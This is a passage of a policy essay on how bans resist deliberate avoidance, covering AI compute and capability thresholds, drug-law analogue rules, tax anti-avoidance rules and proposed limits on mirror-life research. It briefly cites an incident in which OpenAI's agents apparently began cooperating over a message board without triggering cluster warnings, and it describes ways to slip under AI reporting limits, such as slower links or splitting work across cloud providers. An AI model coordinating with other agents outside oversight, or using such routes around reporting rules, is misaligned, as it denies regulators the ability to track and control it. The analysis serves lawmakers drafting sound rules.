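Under the treaty, a group of chips is a "covered chip cluster" if its capacity exceeds that of 16 H100s. Ansari's earlier paper on hardware describes the reporting rule in Biden's order, which applied only to clusters that had links above 100 gigabits a second and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. An operator could avoid that rule by using slower links, much as Nvidia slowed the A800's links to avoid export controls. The treaty closes this gap by counting chips that work together even if they are far apart and have slow links.

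It also covers people who are not cooperating. If three university departments each keep an eight-chip server in the same building, the servers count as a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them. The bandwidth test may also be too broad, because it adds up all the links. Twenty-six machines with ordinary one-gigabit connections could meet it, although they would need enough AI chips between them to form a cluster.

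The joint-work test is vaguer than the other two but should last longer, since 25 gigabits a second will eventually be a trivial speed. Its main weakness is that it groups chips rather than agents. OpenAI's agents could have begun to cooperate while running on chips that already counted as a cluster, and the rule would not have triggered a new warning.

**Ease of modification.** Sanders and Casar's early summary covered systems with the forbidden capabilities and any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. This would stop a company from keeping a model just short of the prohibition and finishing it when needed. But the summary didn't specify who must find the modification easy, or how much time and money an easy one may take. The training took only twenty-six minutes, but somebody first had to work out which thousand examples to use. Once the researchers published their method, many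 more people could repeat it, so an existing model could become illegal because of research by people unconnected to it.

A long enough series of easy modifications, each producing a better model, may turn a harmless model into a superintelligence. An enforcer can't tell from the phrase how many steps count as one modification, and a broad reading could cover ordinary translation software.

The sponsors' press release for the introduced bill dropped the phrase, but the bill would temporarily restrict modifications. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had established safety rules. This is easier to apply because an enforcer doesn't have to predict what a modification will do. But as The Standard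 describes it, the pause would also prevent developers from training these systems to refuse more dangerous requests, and it would leave people free to modify smaller models.

Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The drafters could then restore the phrase and set a maximum cost for an "easy" modification, although that limit would become outdated as methods improved.

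**Intent to split.** American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and must add together the deposits they know a person made on the same business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday avoids this rule. A separate law therefore makes it a crime to divide deposits to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally. For years the tax authority used this law to seize money from small businesses that had committed no other offence. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money from illegal sources or money split up to conceal another crime.

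A similar law for AI could add up a customer's computation over a year and forbid splitting a project to stay below a limit. Ansari warns that a customer refused by one cloud provider can spread the work across several. He describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip use and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, but one provider's records don't include work done elsewhere. A central register would solve that problem, but customers would lose some privacy. It would also cast suspicion on researchers who use several providers only because none has enough chips available.

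Only the joint-work test fits the Hugging Face incident well, and only if drafters extend it from chips to agents. The EU's rule would not apply, because the agents cooperated without retraining their models. A law against splitting would not apply either, because OpenAI had not divided a forbidden project to avoid a limit. The "easily modified" clause might have covered every agent in advance, because the agents needed only access to a message board to cooperate, but it would then also cover agents that never cooperated. A joint-work test for agents would still include harmless groups, such as a hundred customer-service agents that share a list of complaints. Enforcers should therefore use it only to decide what to test as a unit, and use the capability definition to decide whether that unit is forbidden.

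### The biology model as one copy and as a thousand

The thousand copies of the hypothetical biology model may not be separate objects. A chip can hold one set of weights in memory and use it for many conversations at once, so an inspector who looked for a thousand files might find only a few. A ban would do better to define a "copy" as one running agent with its own task and notes.

Suppose the model has 30 billion parameters and each copy writes 100 tokens a second. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a thousand copies perform 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a year they would perform about 1.9 × 10²³, more than a third of the computation used in the model's pre-training, and none of it would count as training. The table applies the definitions and aggregation rules to this case.

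| Definition or rule | One copy | A thousand cooperating copies with laboratory tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model as a set of parameters | One model | The same model |
| System including its software | One system | Probably one larger system |
| EU rule, if another company did the post-training | Not a new provider, because post-training used only a tenth of the original computation | The same |
| Treaty's chip cluster | Not a cluster | Depends on how many chips the copies need |
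| "Easily modified" | Forbidden if the thousand copies are, and adding copies is an easy modification | Forbidden if they have the prohibited capabilities |
| Ban on splitting | Doesn't apply | Applies only if the developer separated the copies to avoid a limit |

Whether the treaty covers the chip cluster depends on how efficiently the chips run. At full speed, about six H100s could run the thousand copies, well below the limit of 16. At less than 38 per cent of full speed, the developer would need more than 16, and the cluster would be covered. Better software could therefore take the same thousand copies, with the same abilities, outside the treaty's definition.

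A capability ban is more useful if it treats cooperating copies as one system. If each copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of completing a forbidden design task, as assumed earlier, an enforcer could reasonably permit one copy but forbid a thousand that can share results and recognise a success. The permit would need to specify how many copies may work together and which tools they may use. The enforcer could check those conditions on the developer's servers, but if the developer published the weights, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies.

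## Lists, classes and catch-all clauses against deliberate avoidance

Drug law has the longest record of people designing products to get around its wording. When a government bans a molecule, a chemist can change a few atoms and sell the result legally until the government bans that too. Drafters have responded by banning individual substances, classes defined by chemical structure, anything that resembles a listed drug, and any substance that has a stated effect on the brain. The last two are *catch-all clauses*, which cover unlisted items that share a stated effect or purpose.

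### Listing single substances

A list gives the clearest warning, because a seller can look up whether a substance is legal. The US Controlled Substances Act has five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

New drugs appear faster than governments can list them. The *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), counted 50 substances that countries reported for the first time in 2025, about one a week. That is roughly half the peak of the mid-2010s, but the agency was monitoring 1,050 substances by the end of the year. One of them, HHC, is an altered form of a compound in the cannabis plant. Sellers introduced it to Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis, and it came under international control only in December 2025. By then Europe had 40 drugs of this type, and sellers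 were offering some of them as replacements for HHC.

If 50 new drugs appear each year and listing each one takes three years, about 150 drugs will be waiting for a listing at any time. Some countries banned HHC sooner on their own, and the EU can also move faster. Its scientists assessed three new stimulants in 2025, and the European Commission adopted controls on them in January 2026. But the number waiting can't fall to zero, because a drug has to appear before anyone can list it.

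### Defining a class by chemical structure

In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a class of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, after years of banning them individually. The *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent. The ban covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change, unless officials have listed that substance separately. Each kind is defined by a part of the molecule and what is attached to it or replaces it.

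Five kinds of change to fentanyl cover many molecules because chemists can combine them. If each of five places on the molecule had only four alternatives to the original, there would be 5⁵ − 1, or 3,124, versions besides fentanyl itself. The actual class includes thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), and the effects of many of them are unknown.

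This definition is almost as precise as a list, because a competent chemist can check a molecule against the five changes without knowing its effects on people. The definition can therefore include inactive substances, and it misses dangerous opioids that are unrelated to fentanyl or altered in other ways. Several rival bills would have created a quick procedure for removing controls on substances that turned out to be harmless. The HALT Act has none, so the DEA would have to use its slower ordinary procedure.

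The Act does have a good way to warn sellers. The attorney general may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, which sellers can check for known drugs. A substance missing from the list is still illegal if it fits the definition.

The Act's supporters claimed more for it than the evidence shows. Senator John Cornyn's office (2025) called it "essential to stopping the flow of illicit fentanyl". But the class excludes fentanyl itself, which other parts of the law already controlled, and the temporary ban had already been in force for seven years. In that time fentanyl's relatives became much rarer on the American market while fentanyl kept spreading. Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* gives the number of people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking:

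| Fiscal year | Fentanyl | Fentanyl analogues | Analogues as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 895 | 126 | 12% |
| 2024 | 3,639 | 348 | 9% |

Sentences depend on what the police pursue as well as on what dealers sell, so these figures are only a rough guide to supply. Prosecutors rarely needed the new class, which accounted for two of the sentences in 2019 and one in 2020. The effect on deaths is even harder to measure. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* reported in 2021 that nobody knew how many people these substances had killed. China adopted a similar ban soon after the American one, so Chinese law may explain more of the fall in supply.

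China's July 2021 class ban on synthetic cannabinoids also affected Europe, where supplies of the leading compounds fell markedly. Some production then seems to have moved to Europe. Dutch authorities seized over 107 kilograms of one of those compounds in 2024.

In July 2025 China banned the nitazenes, a family of opioids that can be hundreds of times as potent as heroin. Since 2019 they had largely replaced fentanyl's relatives in Europe, and Reuters reports that they were tied to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the number in 2023. According to the European Union Drugs Agency, preliminary evidence suggests that China's ban may substantially reduce the supply. The agency also warns that another family of opioids, the orphines, may replace them. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people exposed to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

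All seven new opioids reported in 2024 were nitazenes, according to EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness*. In 2025, three of the seven were nitazenes and three were orphines. European countries reported all three orphines between February and June, before the Chinese ban took effect, so the ban did not create them. Manufacturers may have seen the ban coming, or they may have been trying out new families anyway. Either way, the orphines were available when the nitazenes became harder to get, and a class defined by the structure of nitazenes doesn't cover them.

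### Similarity to a listed drug

The US Analogue Act of 1986 tries to cover drugs that nobody has made yet. Courts must treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if its seller means people to consume it and it is an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II. US Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) sets out the three parts of the definition:

1. The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug.
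2. It has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect that is substantially similar to the listed drug's, or greater.
3. The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

The statute puts "or" between the second and third parts and no connecting word after the first. In McFadden's case the government accepted that it had to prove the first part and one of the others, and the court assumed without deciding that this was right. If any single part were enough, someone who sold flour as a substitute for cocaine would legally be dealing in a Schedule I drug.

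The Act can apply to a new drug before officials list it. In *United States v. Demott* (2018), prosecutors used it against people who had sold two substances that were not yet on any schedule. Officials later added both to Schedule I.

However, "substantially similar" is a standard, and the Act doesn't say how to measure similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one substance because expert chemists disagreed about whether the substance resembled a listed drug. Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that the Justice Department finds analogue cases burdensome because each one raises "complex chemical and scientific issues". Some synthetic drugs may not qualify as analogues because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several kinds of drug.

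Vague wording also makes it unclear what a defendant has to know to be guilty. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels used the Act's language and described the contents as "not for human consumption" or free of listed drugs and their analogues. A jury convicted him after the trial judge told it, in effect, that McFadden needed to know only that the powders had drug-like effects and were meant for people to consume.

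The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance, which they can do in either of two ways:

- He knew that the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was.
- He knew which substance it was, including the features that make it an analogue, even if he didn't know that the law controlled it.

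The Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's ruling and sent the case back for that court to decide whether the mistake had mattered. It added that, if the statute were ambiguous, requiring this knowledge would ease concerns about vagueness. That seems true for a courier who has no idea what is in the packet. The requirement is less helpful to a chemist who knows the molecule exactly and honestly believes it is different enough to be legal, because nobody can look up the answer. In McFadden's own case, the labels suggest that he had read the Act, so a jury could treat his attempt to avoid it as evidence of what he knew.

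### Forbidding an effect

Legislators could have prevented the switch from one family of opioids to another by defining the drugs by their effects. A 2019 American bill would have added to Schedule I all drugs that activate the brain's main opioid receptor. That definition would cover nitazenes and probably orphines without naming either, but it would also cover morphine, so hospitals would need an exception.

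Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act forbids people to make, supply, import or export any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. On its own, this definition would ban coffee, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control, along with activities such as health care and research. Possession is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

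The courts soon had to interpret the exemptions in cases about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which hospitals use for pain relief and many people inhale for fun. Some sellers argued that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2017 that this depends on the case, and that canisters not made for medical use and sold purely for recreation were not medicines. In 2018 the same court rejected other defendants' argument that the gas was not psychoactive within the Act's meaning. The same gas can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what it is for, much as chlorine can under the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion.

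The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reported that police had identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling the drugs and another 31 shops that had closed. The share of past-year users who got them from a shop fell from 25 to 13 per cent, though the survey had changed its question to include nitrous oxide. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. But street dealers took over much of the trade, nitrous oxide use did not appear to change, and use in prisons continued or in some cases rose. Deaths fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland.

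Ministers had also wanted to end the "cat and mouse" game in which chemists keep altering molecules to escape the law. The review found, on limited evidence, that new substances were still appearing. It suggested that chemists were still trying to avoid foreign laws, or Britain's older Misuse of Drugs Act, which has heavier penalties. New compounds may also help sellers under the 2016 Act, because prosecutors can't proceed over a compound until a laboratory has tested it.

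The government was assessing its own law when it concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims, and it acknowledged that a nationwide ban leaves no comparison group. Still, courts had upheld the definition in every type of challenge, and by 2018 nobody had needed to amend the exemptions, which is a good record for such broad wording. But lists were still necessary. Ministers moved 29 drugs to the older Act in June 2017 alone, so that more harmful drugs would carry heavier penalties, and they did the same with nitrous oxide in 2023.

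### What broader wording costs

| Definition | How a designer can escape it | Harmless things it covers | Warning it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Change the molecule | Very few | Anyone can look up the substance |
| Structural class | Make a change the law doesn't mention, or use another family | Inactive relatives | A chemist can work it out |
| Similarity | Make something that experts consider different | Relatives that sellers promote as drugs but that don't work | Experts may disagree until a jury decides |
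| Effect | Hide the sale or claim an exemption | Any mild psychoactive substance without an exemption | Clear for familiar drugs, but new ones need tests |

Broader wording generally leaves fewer gaps, but it also covers more harmless things and gives people less warning of what is banned. Replacing a list with a structural class closes thousands of gaps with little loss of clarity, because chemists can agree about structure. Moving from a structural class to "substantially similar" loses much more clarity, because experts can dispute what the wording covers. The British Act is broader than either, but its central question, whether a substance affects the mind, is often easier to answer than whether two molecules are alike.

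### General anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities also deal with well-paid people who design products to get around the wording of the law. Many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authority cancel the benefit of a scheme even if every step obeyed the specific rules. Britain's version, from 2013, applies if a main purpose of the scheme was to gain a tax advantage and it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The repetition is deliberate, so that a scheme survives if a sensible person could consider it reasonable, even if the judge doesn't. An independent panel must also give an opinion before the authority acts. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel rejected a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion.

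A similar rule in an AI ban could cover products designed to fall just below a limit, as Nvidia's H20 chip was. It would rarely need updating, because it refers to the purposes of the other rules instead of to any technology. But the tax rule works partly because its errors and delays cost only money. The authority can collect the tax years later, but an enforcer can't recover a dangerous model once its developer has published the weights. A ban would have to apply the rule before the system existed, and probably back it with prison sentences. The word "reasonable" gives people rather little warning of what they could be imprisoned for.

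### Applying drug-law techniques to AI

AI models are even easier to vary than drugs. A drug maker needs a laboratory and ingredients for each new molecule, while a developer can produce many versions of a model by adjusting its training, sometimes in minutes. AI systems could also help search a law for gaps. A list of forbidden models would therefore fail faster than a list of forbidden drugs, since a slightly retrained copy is technically a different model.

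AI has no agreed equivalent of chemical structure, which makes the obvious remedy, prohibiting a whole class, hard to draft. Drug classes work because a laboratory can identify a molecule and because related molecules often have related effects. Drafters could define a class of AI systems by their basic design, but a translation tool and a system that breaks into computers may both be transformers. They could compare weights, but two models with very different weights may have the same skill, for instance if a developer distilled one from the other. A similarity clause would have the same problem, and experts would have no established science to argue from.

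The remaining option is to define the ban by effects or, for AI, by capabilities. A laboratory result for a drug holds for every packet of the same substance, but a model's abilities also depend on its tools, its instructions and the number of copies working together. Britain could also exempt the main lawful psychoactive substances in a short schedule, whereas nobody could list all the lawful uses of a general AI system.

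Drug law can also succeed without being complete. If a ban on new drugs halves their use, it has done a lot of good, and officials can learn from seizures and poisonings which families of drugs they have missed. A ban on AI that could destroy humanity can't rely on learning from its failures.

A list would no longer cover the hypothetical biology model once the developer retrained and renamed it. A class of "models trained on biological data" would remain effective for longer, but it would include most of the software that vaccine laboratories use. A clause covering any model "substantially similar" to a banned weapons model would leave a jury to decide whether similarity means the same training data, design or test results. A ban on the ability to design biological weapons fits best, because it would still cover a retrained model unless the model had lost that ability. The developer would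 then have to find out whether the model has the ability before knowing whether it is legal.

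## The boundary of prohibited mirror-life research

Drug laws can ban a whole class of substances because chemists can identify a molecule by its structure, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Scientists could likewise recognise *mirror life*, a hypothetical kind of organism, by a physical property of its molecules, and many of them want to ban it before anyone makes it. A precise and lasting ban should be easier to write for mirror life than for AI. The hard part is deciding how much of the research leading towards it to forbid as well.

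### Molecules with a handedness

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property called *chirality*. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but one can't take the other's place. Living things almost always make DNA and RNA from "right-handed" building blocks and proteins from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

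*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) explains that evolution could not produce a mirror organism from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. One could come only from a laboratory, and until recently some laboratories hoped to make one. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded three million dollars to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Five years later, recipients of that grant were among the 38 scientists who argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms. They also released a 299-page technical report on the risks.

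### The evidence for the danger

The scientists' main concern is mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium or might respond too weakly. Immune cells normally cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments that Adamala and colleagues cite, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. People born with a defect in one important immune pathway often die young, and mirror bacteria might evade several.

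Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply without being adapted to any particular host. The scientists therefore fear that one strain could infect many species of animals and plants.

Mirror bacteria would also escape some of their natural enemies. Phages, viruses that kill many bacteria, have to fit the molecules of their victims. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-signed the warning, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist normal phages, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary bacteria, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but they could use some nutrients that have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues conclude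 that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Nobody has tested any of this on a mirror bacterium, because none exists. The immune experiments used separate molecules, and a whole cell might behave differently. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of an American workshop in September 2025, reports that other scientists have suggested immune systems might recognise the mirror sugars on a mirror bacterium's surface. It also mentions evidence that some antibodies prefer right-handed amino acids, so the body might be able to make antibodies against mirror proteins. British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Michael Kay, a biochemist who co-signed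 the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there isn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

The prediction about phages seems the most secure, since it follows almost directly from chemistry. The prediction about immunity has some experimental support. It is much less certain that mirror bacteria would thrive in soil and seawater, where they would face competitors that can eat more kinds of food. Researchers can reduce these doubts by testing mirror molecules on immune cells, but settling them would require making the organism.

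The case for a ban doesn't depend on the worst outcome being likely. Adamala and colleagues think that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts could do irreversible harm, and that treatments and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what would be at risk. They also see little benefit in creating mirror organisms, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

### From drugs to a living cell

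Research towards a mirror cell involves several products, most of which are useful in themselves. An *enzyme* is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a *ribosome* is the structure in every cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions.

| Step | Lawful benefit | How close it comes to a living mirror cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror peptides (short proteins), DNA and RNA | Longer-lasting drugs, sensors, data storage | Far, because the molecules can't copy themselves |
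| Mirror enzymes | Making longer mirror molecules, and perhaps breaking down plastics | Nearer, because some of them copy mirror DNA |
| Mirror ribosome | Making many different mirror proteins for drugs and materials | Much nearer, though a cell needs many other parts |
| Self-replicating mirror cell | Manufacturing mirror molecules, and perhaps treating disease with living cells | The forbidden result |

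The body's enzymes quickly break down ordinary peptides but not their mirror images, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria*. Mirror peptides make good drugs because they can last longer in the body. The same resistance to enzymes might make mirror bacteria dangerous, so the property is dual-use.

Scientists have already taken some of these steps. They can make large, working mirror proteins, and *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender et al., 2025) reports that one laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome and mirror enzymes that copy mirror DNA. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, is working towards a complete mirror ribosome, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

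A separate line of research aims to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, but anyone who learned to build an ordinary bacterium this way could use the same method with mirror parts. Scientists do not yet have the mirror parts or the method, according to a biotechnology company's co-founder quoted in BBC Science Focus.

The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025) reports that researchers expect a mirror microbe to be possible in 10 to 30 years, with about half a billion dollars of investment. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the geneticist George Church, another signatory of the warning, thinks a sufficiently mischievous person could already start on one using published work.

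### Where scientists and governments would draw the line

Adamala and colleagues want to forbid research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria. Because goals are easy to hide, they also want to prevent anyone from producing either of two components:

- a mirror genome, or an equivalent set of mirror genes;
- the full set of a cell's mirror proteins, or an equivalent set sufficient for building a mirror cell.

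They would monitor purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. They recommend no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for other purposes, and they want most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

Evans and colleagues, a group of two synthetic biologists, two ethicists and a philosopher, agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They complain that the *Science* article says little about which earlier research is acceptable. That is a little unfair, since it names two forbidden components and several permitted kinds of work, but it does leave a wide gap between them. The group proposes five candidate barriers, from earliest to latest:

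1. building an ordinary ribosome from scratch;
2. building a mirror ribosome;
3. enclosing mirror machinery in a cell wall or membrane;
4. making a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory;
5. making one that can reproduce outside it.

They don't insist on any of these, but they suggest that the mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step "for now".

Funders and official bodies have mostly focused on the final organism. Several American funders have confirmed they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In July 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee released a draft report recommending a precautionary global moratorium, although the law professor Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that nobody has a way to enforce one. Germany's biosafety commission recognised both the possible danger of mirror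 life and the value of mirror drugs, and supported further discussion. Much of that discussion takes place at meetings backed by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee members all co-wrote the *Science* article.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, goes further and forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Work on a biological agent counts as this if it "seeks", causes or substantially risks causing any of seven outcomes, and if it could also have serious consequences for society. One of the outcomes is "enhancing the harmful consequences" of the agent, which, according to a footnote, "includes creation of mirror organisms".

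Neither the footnote nor the rest of the policy defines a mirror organism. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of either that can cause harm, so a scientist assembling harmless mirror molecules might claim not to be working with an agent. Another scientist, who thinks mirror bacteria would soon starve in the wild, might argue that creating them could not have serious consequences. Officials would probably reject both arguments, because otherwise the footnote would have little effect, but a separate clause that defined mirror organisms would have prevented them.

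The policy is also a condition on funding, not a criminal law. A researcher or institution that breaks it can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the policy acknowledges that stopping everyone would require legislation.

The next table applies three of these lines to the same products. The middle column shows the results if lawmakers forbid the mirror ribosome and everything beyond it.

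| Product | Adamala and colleagues | A line at the mirror ribosome | US funding policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror peptide drug | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Complete mirror genome | Forbidden | Permitted | Unclear |
| Mirror ribosome | Not named, so it depends on the goal | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Mirror cell that can't reproduce | Forbidden if it needs a full set of genes or proteins | Forbidden | Depends on whether it is an "organism" |
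| Self-replicating mirror cell | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two bans differ on the genome and the ribosome. Each ban forbids the one that the other allows, so neither is simply stricter. Two of the scientists in Evans's group, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, also signed the *Science* article. A permanent ban could forbid both, since a living mirror cell would need genes and a way to make proteins.

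### The dispute over the mirror ribosome

Evans and colleagues think a good barrier needs a clear boundary and a reason for putting it there. A proposal to allow gene editing only for "serious" diseases fails because people disagree about which diseases are serious. An intelligence-based limit on which animals' embryos can be mixed with human cells fails because nothing would justify stopping at rats instead of pigs. By contrast, they argue that the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that descendants inherit has held for 50 years.

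The mirror ribosome passes both tests. It would be obvious that a scientist had made one, and a cell can't live without a ribosome. At the workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line because it could open a route to a system that copies itself. Evans and colleagues add that the next clear barrier, enclosing the machinery in a membrane, comes so late in the process that scientists and companies with money invested might be hard to stop there.

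But clear lines don't stop everyone. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui implanted gene-edited embryos in women despite the line that Evans and colleagues admire. Because the line was clear, everyone could see that he had crossed it. The harm was limited to a few people, but the harm from a single violation involving a mirror bacterium might be irreversible.

*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the long and expensive foundational research themselves, so the way to stop them is "to not do their work for them". On this view, the ban needs a *firebreak*, a gap between the last permitted step and the forbidden organism that is too wide for a small group to cross. The article accepts that this may sacrifice useful science.

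A late barrier might be enough to make scientists who obey the rules pause and reflect. Under the firebreak argument, the barrier has to come earlier, because it must work against people who ignore the rules but can read what obedient scientists publish.

Opponents of drawing the line early doubt that a mirror ribosome is so close to a mirror organism. Joel Schneider, another workshop participant, said that significant technical hurdles may separate a mirror ribosome from a self-replicating organism. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary ribosome from scratch. Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, warned that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. A mirror ribosome might make new drugs much easier to produce, and a ban would deny patients that benefit.

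The early line still seems the better choice for a ban meant to last. If it turns out to be too early, chemists can keep making mirror drugs by slower methods, so the loss is real but limited, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of drawing the line too late. But taken far enough, this reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Evans and colleagues point out that all biochemistry produces knowledge that could eventually help create mirror life. A line at the *ordinary* ribosome would give a wider safety margin, but it would also stop research that has no direct connection with mirror life.

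None of these proposals was written as a permanent ban. Evans and colleagues want researchers to stop and reassess at each barrier. Adamala and colleagues would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe, and they want regular reviews as new routes appear. The American policy requires a review at least every four years. Charo warned the workshop about moratoriums that don't specify what would end them. In 2015 the organisers of a gene-editing summit proposed a moratorium until there was "societal consensus", without defining the term. She considers this a disguised prohibition. If drafters want a permanent prohibition, they should say so and apply it to the organism, while leaving the earlier lines open to change as evidence emerges.

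### Partial and hybrid cells

Participants in the National Academies workshop defined mirror life as a synthetic self-replicating organism "made entirely from molecules of the opposite chirality from natural life". This definition was sensible for a discussion but would make a poor law, because a laboratory could evade it by leaving one molecule of natural chirality in the cell.

A ban on cells with only right-handed amino acids would not cover a perfect mirror copy of a natural bacterium. Bacteria use a few right-handed amino acids in their cell walls, and the mirror copy would have left-handed ones in the same places. So the definition has to compare each molecule with its natural counterpart.

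Drafters could instead set a proportion and forbid, for example, any cell in which at least 95 per cent of the proteins are mirror proteins. But a cell with 94 per cent would be legal, though it would probably be much the same. Nobody knows what proportion would defeat an immune system, and which molecules are reversed might matter more than how many.

A broader definition would forbid any reproducing cell that carries mirror genes or makes mirror proteins from genetic instructions. This closes the gap left by "entirely", because adding ordinary parts wouldn't make the cell legal. It would also cover an otherwise ordinary bacterium engineered to make one mirror drug, which might be harmless because immune systems and phages could still recognise the rest of it. But Adamala and colleagues warn that a natural bacterium engineered to make mirror molecules might be the starting point for a gradual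 conversion into a mirror bacterium. A ban that excluded hybrids would therefore allow an indirect route to mirror life in which no single change looked like the creation of a new form of life.

The term "self-replicating" causes similar trouble. Scientists could design a mirror cell that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory. It would reproduce there but could not sustain itself outside, so a ban on "self-sufficient" mirror organisms might permit it. Adamala and colleagues want to forbid such cells because accidents and evolution can defeat the safeguard, and someone else could deliberately remove it far more easily than build the cell. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and co-signatory, imagines a future drug company promising to keep its mirror life safely contained, according to Noema. Such a company could use an exception for contained cells to get around the ban.

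Wording can also cover too much. Charo recalled that early bans on human cloning often defined it so badly that they included laboratory work unrelated to making babies. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s also covered embryo research, because they defined a fetus as the product of conception, which begins with a fertilised egg. A ban on "mirror biology" meant to prevent mirror bacteria would make the same kind of mistake, because it would also forbid drugs made from mirror-image molecules.

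### Why handedness makes the ban easier to word

Despite these problems, mirror life is much easier to define than dangerous AI. A chemist can measure a molecule's handedness directly, while the results of testing an AI model depend on how hard evaluators try to draw out its abilities. The definition of a mirror genome will also still hold in 500 years, whereas a limit on computation would become outdated if better methods let developers build a dangerous AI with a hundredth of the computation needed today.

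The ban on the organism itself also needs few exceptions, because people can get most of the expected benefits of mirror cells in other ways. The law could therefore forbid mirror cells for every purpose. By contrast, a ban on AI that can find software flaws would take a useful tool from defenders.

Timing also helps, because nobody owns, sells or depends on a mirror bacterium, and the co-signatories don't believe that anyone is now trying to make one. By contrast, when MIRI published its proposed computing limit, the public already had copies of many AI models above it. Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing, according to *Smithsonian Magazine*. There is no such agreement about superintelligence, which several large companies are trying to build.

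### Where the same difficulties return

The advantages apply mainly to the organism, but an enforcer has to act before anyone makes it. RAND's July 2026 strategy, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It also finds few reliable warning signs that governments could use to decide when to tighten the rules. Enforcement therefore depends on the earlier steps, which are less well defined.

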